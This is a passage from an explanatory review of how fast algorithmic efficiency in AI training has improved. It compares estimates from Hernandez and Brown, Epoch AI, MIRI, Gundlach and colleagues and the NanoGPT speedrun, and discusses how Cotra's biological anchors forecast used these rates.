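Whitfill also found a coding error in the 2024 analysis. Anson Ho, its joint first author, reported in a February 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter that the error had little effect on the numbers. With updated data, however, the 95% interval is 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a halving time between 2 and 20 months. This range includes 16 months, which the original interval excluded.

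In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) partly dealt with the objection by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. Using 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, they found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between two periods centred about a year and a half apart, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. This progress was not steady, since the estimate for the period in between is already as high as for the last one. Efficiency also varied widely within a single company, whose more efficient models could get 41 times as much out of their compute as its less efficient ones.

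### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two other recent studies avoid much of Whitfill's problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that use the same methods but differ in size.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a system completes in half of its attempts. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with an increase of about 0.45% in time horizon. They used this relationship to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed trend in time horizon, then factored out the growth in actual compute. This gave an estimate for algorithmic progress of 3.5 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 37. Ho's post lists the estimate as 3.

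*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale, frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained, and each unit of ln(compute) was worth 0.168 points. Dividing the first number by the second and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year. This estimate depends heavily on the second number, which is an average over three families of Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Other methods in the same paper give central estimates from 2.7 to 20.

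The closest recent equivalent to the 2020 method gives a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, fixes a score on an index of benchmarks and fits a line through the models that each set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. Across scores, the median is 16 times a year and a weighted average is about 60. Scher expects 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Few models define each line, so a single one can change it drastically. At one score the method gives 30,000 times a year, which Ho's post treats as an obvious outlier.

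Tracking the most efficient models can also give a different estimate from averaging over all models. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for shared progress. Including smaller developers increases the 50-fold reduction to nearly 8,000-fold.

In the Epoch AI post, Ho reviewed most of these estimates and gave a personal best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho said the guess was rough and might change from one day to the next.

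### What the estimates include

Unlike the 2020 study, the language model estimates do not hold the training data fixed, and Ho now suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress they measure. Developers filter their data much more carefully than they used to and write some of it to teach the skills they want. Some of the measured savings also come from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate.

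Most of the newer estimates also include some post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length before answering, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. The newer estimates capture post-training only in part because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho's guess of 10 is meant to include all post-training. Some of the measured gain may also come from increases in scale rather than new methods, as the next section explains.

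| Estimate | Domain and period | Method | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Better data or post-training included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed accuracy | 16 | 1.7 | Neither |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision, 2012–2022 | Fitted equation | 9 | 2.5 (1.4–10) | Possibly some better data |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 8.4 | 2.7 (now 1.5–64) | Better data |
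| Whitfill and colleagues | Language, 2019–2025 | Time horizon, less growth in compute | 6.6 | 3.5 (2–37) | Better data, some post-training |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language, 2022–2025 | Fitted equation with developer effects | about 7 | about 3.5 | Better data, some post-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language, 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 4.6 | 6 (1–50) | Better data, some post-training |
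| Scher, for MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach a fixed score | 3 | 16 (median) | Better data, some post-training |
| Ho's guess in the Epoch AI post | Language, early 2026 | Judgement | 3.6 | 10 (2–50) | Both |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Ho's 80% range and the spread across Llama families in the 2025 paper. Estimates that include more things tend to have higher yearly factors, but their periods and methods also differ, so the table can't show how much each thing contributes. In line with this pattern, Gundlach found progress of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, close to the 1.7 from 2020.

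Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the organisation's work on the subject, shows no newer rate between Ho's post and September 2026. Other authors still use different parts of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, still draws on the halving times of 8.4 and 9 months for its baseline. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, the low end would reduce the compute needed 27-fold and the high end 216,000-fold.

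## Applying the rate to larger models and long-range forecasts

The AlexNet comparison used training runs that were small even by the standards of 2020. In a section they described as more speculative than the rest of the paper, Hernandez and Brown applied the result to the largest runs in the field. For the growth in compute from 2012 to 2018, they used the 300,000-fold figure from OpenAI's earlier analysis, "AI and Compute", by Dario Amodei and Hernandez. Over the same period, efficiency at AlexNet's level rose 25-fold. (The 44-fold gain came only in 2019.) They multiplied the two:

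300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

This was Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. For a 2018 system, with 2012 as the base year, effective compute is the amount of compute needed to match it by scaling up 2012 methods. The scaling can include more compute, the parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, but no better methods. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a 2018 budget, but nobody can observe that.

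At the original Moore's law rate, better chips account for a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves a factor of about 37,500 for higher spending and for using more chips at once. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about a fifth of the 7.5-million-fold increase.

The 300,000-fold factor comes from very large training runs such as AlphaGo Zero's, and the 25-fold factor comes from small image classifiers. The weak point in multiplying them is the assumption that better methods saved the same share of compute in both. Hernandez and Brown called the result only "somewhat defensible".

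Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 25 was probably too low, partly because translation had improved faster, but mainly because the measure leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. They suggested that new capabilities of this kind might represent a further factor of 100 or more.

Hernandez and Brown inferred that efficiency at a task may often rise faster before a system first manages it than afterwards. They reasoned from the extreme case of solving a problem by trying every possible answer. Sorting 20 items by trying every order could take 2.4 × 10^18 attempts, while a good method needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. Most of the improvement in sorting therefore came before anyone could sort a long list.

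This supports the direction of their correction but not its size. The factor depends on which older method would be scaled up, and with brute force it is too large to be meaningful. They recommended plotting each method's performance against its training compute and extending the older method's curve. Researchers later did this for language models.

### Cotra's biological anchors forecast

A few months after the study came out, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, released *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). It forecasts when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast, usually called "biological anchors", estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount, and when somebody will be able to afford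 it. The median date was about 2050.

Cotra considered six hypotheses about the compute needed, most inspired by the human brain or evolution. Each had its own halving time and a limit on how far algorithms could reduce the requirement.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Largest reduction allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 100-fold |
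| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 | 100-fold |
| Information in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Computation done by evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 100,000-fold |

Cotra's main source for the halving times was Hernandez and Brown, but all six of Cotra's halving times are longer than the 16 months in that study. They imply that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 a year, compared with 1.7 in the study. A second source was Grace's survey of six domains, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

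Cotra chose slower rates for two reasons. First, ImageNet and mixed-integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, so researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a side effect of other work. Second, such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before its total training compute halved.

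These arguments are reasonable but don't determine a specific rate. Cotra said there was a great deal of room for judgement and that some readers would adjust the rate the other way. Cotra also wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and warned when announcing it that its estimates were "very much in flux".

### What the 2026 reviews found

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, asked why Cotra's forecast, which had got so much right, now seemed decades too late. He used John Crox's comparison of the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute. But effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, mostly because algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's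 later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. Over ten years, a gain of 1.3 times a year produces a 14-fold improvement, a 16-month halving time produces 180-fold, and a gain of 3 times a year produces 59,000-fold. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would reach a 100-fold limit in just over four years, so anyone correcting Cotra's rates would have to reconsider her limits too.

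Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was too easy a task, but Epoch AI's figures for different thresholds don't support this. The estimated threefold rate also has a very wide margin of error.

On a logarithmic scale, just under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3 comes from Cotra's decision to slow the measured rate, and the rest comes from the difference between Hernandez and Brown's rate and Epoch AI's. Cotra had almost no other measured rates to use, and slowed this one even though Hernandez and Brown, who had declined to forecast, thought it was probably already too low.

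A critic replied to Alexander that better inputs would not fix the method. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is wrong by a factor of two or so, the critic argued, but it fails when the forecaster doesn't understand the quantities, and averaging several anchors then hides the problem. The critic also attributed much of the recent speed-up to models that reason at length before answering. These models use extra compute when they run, which a forecast of training compute leaves out.

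The complaint about guesswork applies mainly to the anchors, since the 16-month figure is a measurement, even if it was the wrong one for this purpose. But one forecaster recalled that, at the time, replacing Cotra's inputs with personal estimates gave a median of about 2030 rather than 2050. Because the result depends so much on the inputs, the model provides little evidence about the date.

A forecast with a fixed halving time also assumes that enough research will be done to sustain it. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this growth had probably helped to sustain the rate they measured. They compared this to chips, where keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If investment in AI research stopped growing, the halving time could lengthen.

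Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, shortened the timeline, moving the median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, and described the original trend forecasts as something "I didn't put very much thought into". One reason was that profitable AI products should attract more research money, and AI systems might do part of the research themselves. The other reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative. None was simply a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, although a reader asked in the comments whether Cotra still assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year.

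### Why one multiplier may not fit every scale

Even a well-measured rate may not carry over from small training runs to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised November 2026). Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs C ÷ f(C). Most earlier studies treat f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C. An improvement is scale-dependent if f grows with C, so that it saves a larger share of compute in larger runs.

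They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one modern improvement at a time, measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A better way of rescaling the values inside the network reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and a better way of representing word order by 1.44. They then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. If the separate gains multiplied, the Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed 7.9 times less.

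Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the network to a car. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a real Model T because its parts don't suit each other, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. The size of this effect is uncertain. Four changes made since 2017 should together give a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain is only 1.33-fold based on fitted trend lines and 2.7-fold based on individual training curves. The AlexNet study avoided this exaggeration by comparing whole networks.

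Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results with this equation:

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes 19% of the Transformer's loss above 1.9 but only 14% of the LSTM's. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target loss gets lower. It needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, as measured before, and 29 times less to reach 4.4.

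The four newer changes showed almost no such effect (a Transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089). But Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave influential advice to put most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, the DeepMind team behind a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. In large runs, the older advice becomes less efficient as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer advice using published formulas, and they don't know how many developers followed either recipe.

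Extending these results to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. The remaining gain is a factor of 2.6. Most of it is a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The 22,000-fold estimate for the same period is still 6.5 times as large as this total.

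For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is about 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law gives in ten years. If this is right, growth in compute and growth in efficiency are not independent. Much of the measured progress came from running larger models with a few good ideas, and it would slow if growth in compute slowed. A forecast that keeps the efficiency rate constant while compute levels off would then overestimate progress.

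The rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Someone extending the LSTM trend could therefore correctly predict years of exponential growth even if nobody invented a new method.

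### How far the small experiments reach

The main objection to these results is that the experiments are very small. In the Epoch AI post, Anson Ho noted that the Transformer runs used up to about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, while the conclusions concern runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Ho was discussing an earlier version of the paper, but the revision still requires extrapolating across most of that gap.

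In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. That calculation keeps the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there is data. Without that constraint, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across both ranges, so the breakdown of the gain is more reliable than the total.

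Tuning could also change the breakdown. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. One earlier study on speech found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but others found that architecture barely affects the scaling exponent.

The experiments also leave out better training data and post-training. Ho noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain but better data can. So the case that multipliers change with scale is good for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, but much weaker for progress in general since then.

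### The NanoGPT speedrun

OpenAI's public list of efficiency records never grew beyond its original entries, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, provides newer measurements of a similar kind. Entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Every record includes the design, training curve and time, so others can see where the gain came from.

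Gundlach estimated from these records that efficiency rose 1.61-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving time of about 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months for AlexNet. Both measurements hold the data fixed and use small models. They also miss improvements that help only in large runs. The match could be a sign that small-scale progress has kept a steady pace since 2012.

But the match may be a coincidence. The speedrun's total gain is roughly 30-fold, and Gundlach spreads it over the seven years since GPT-2, although the contest has existed for only about two. This makes sense if entrants were mostly collecting ideas from the whole period. Counting from 2024 instead gives a gain of more than fivefold a year.

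Some of the gain is also specific to the contest. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach infers a 6.8-fold gain from the speedrun, while the experiments with Fogelson and colleagues predict a gain of only 2.9-fold. Adding rough estimates for better data and better use of it raises the speedrun's rate to about 2.2-fold a year, a halving time of 10 or 11 months.
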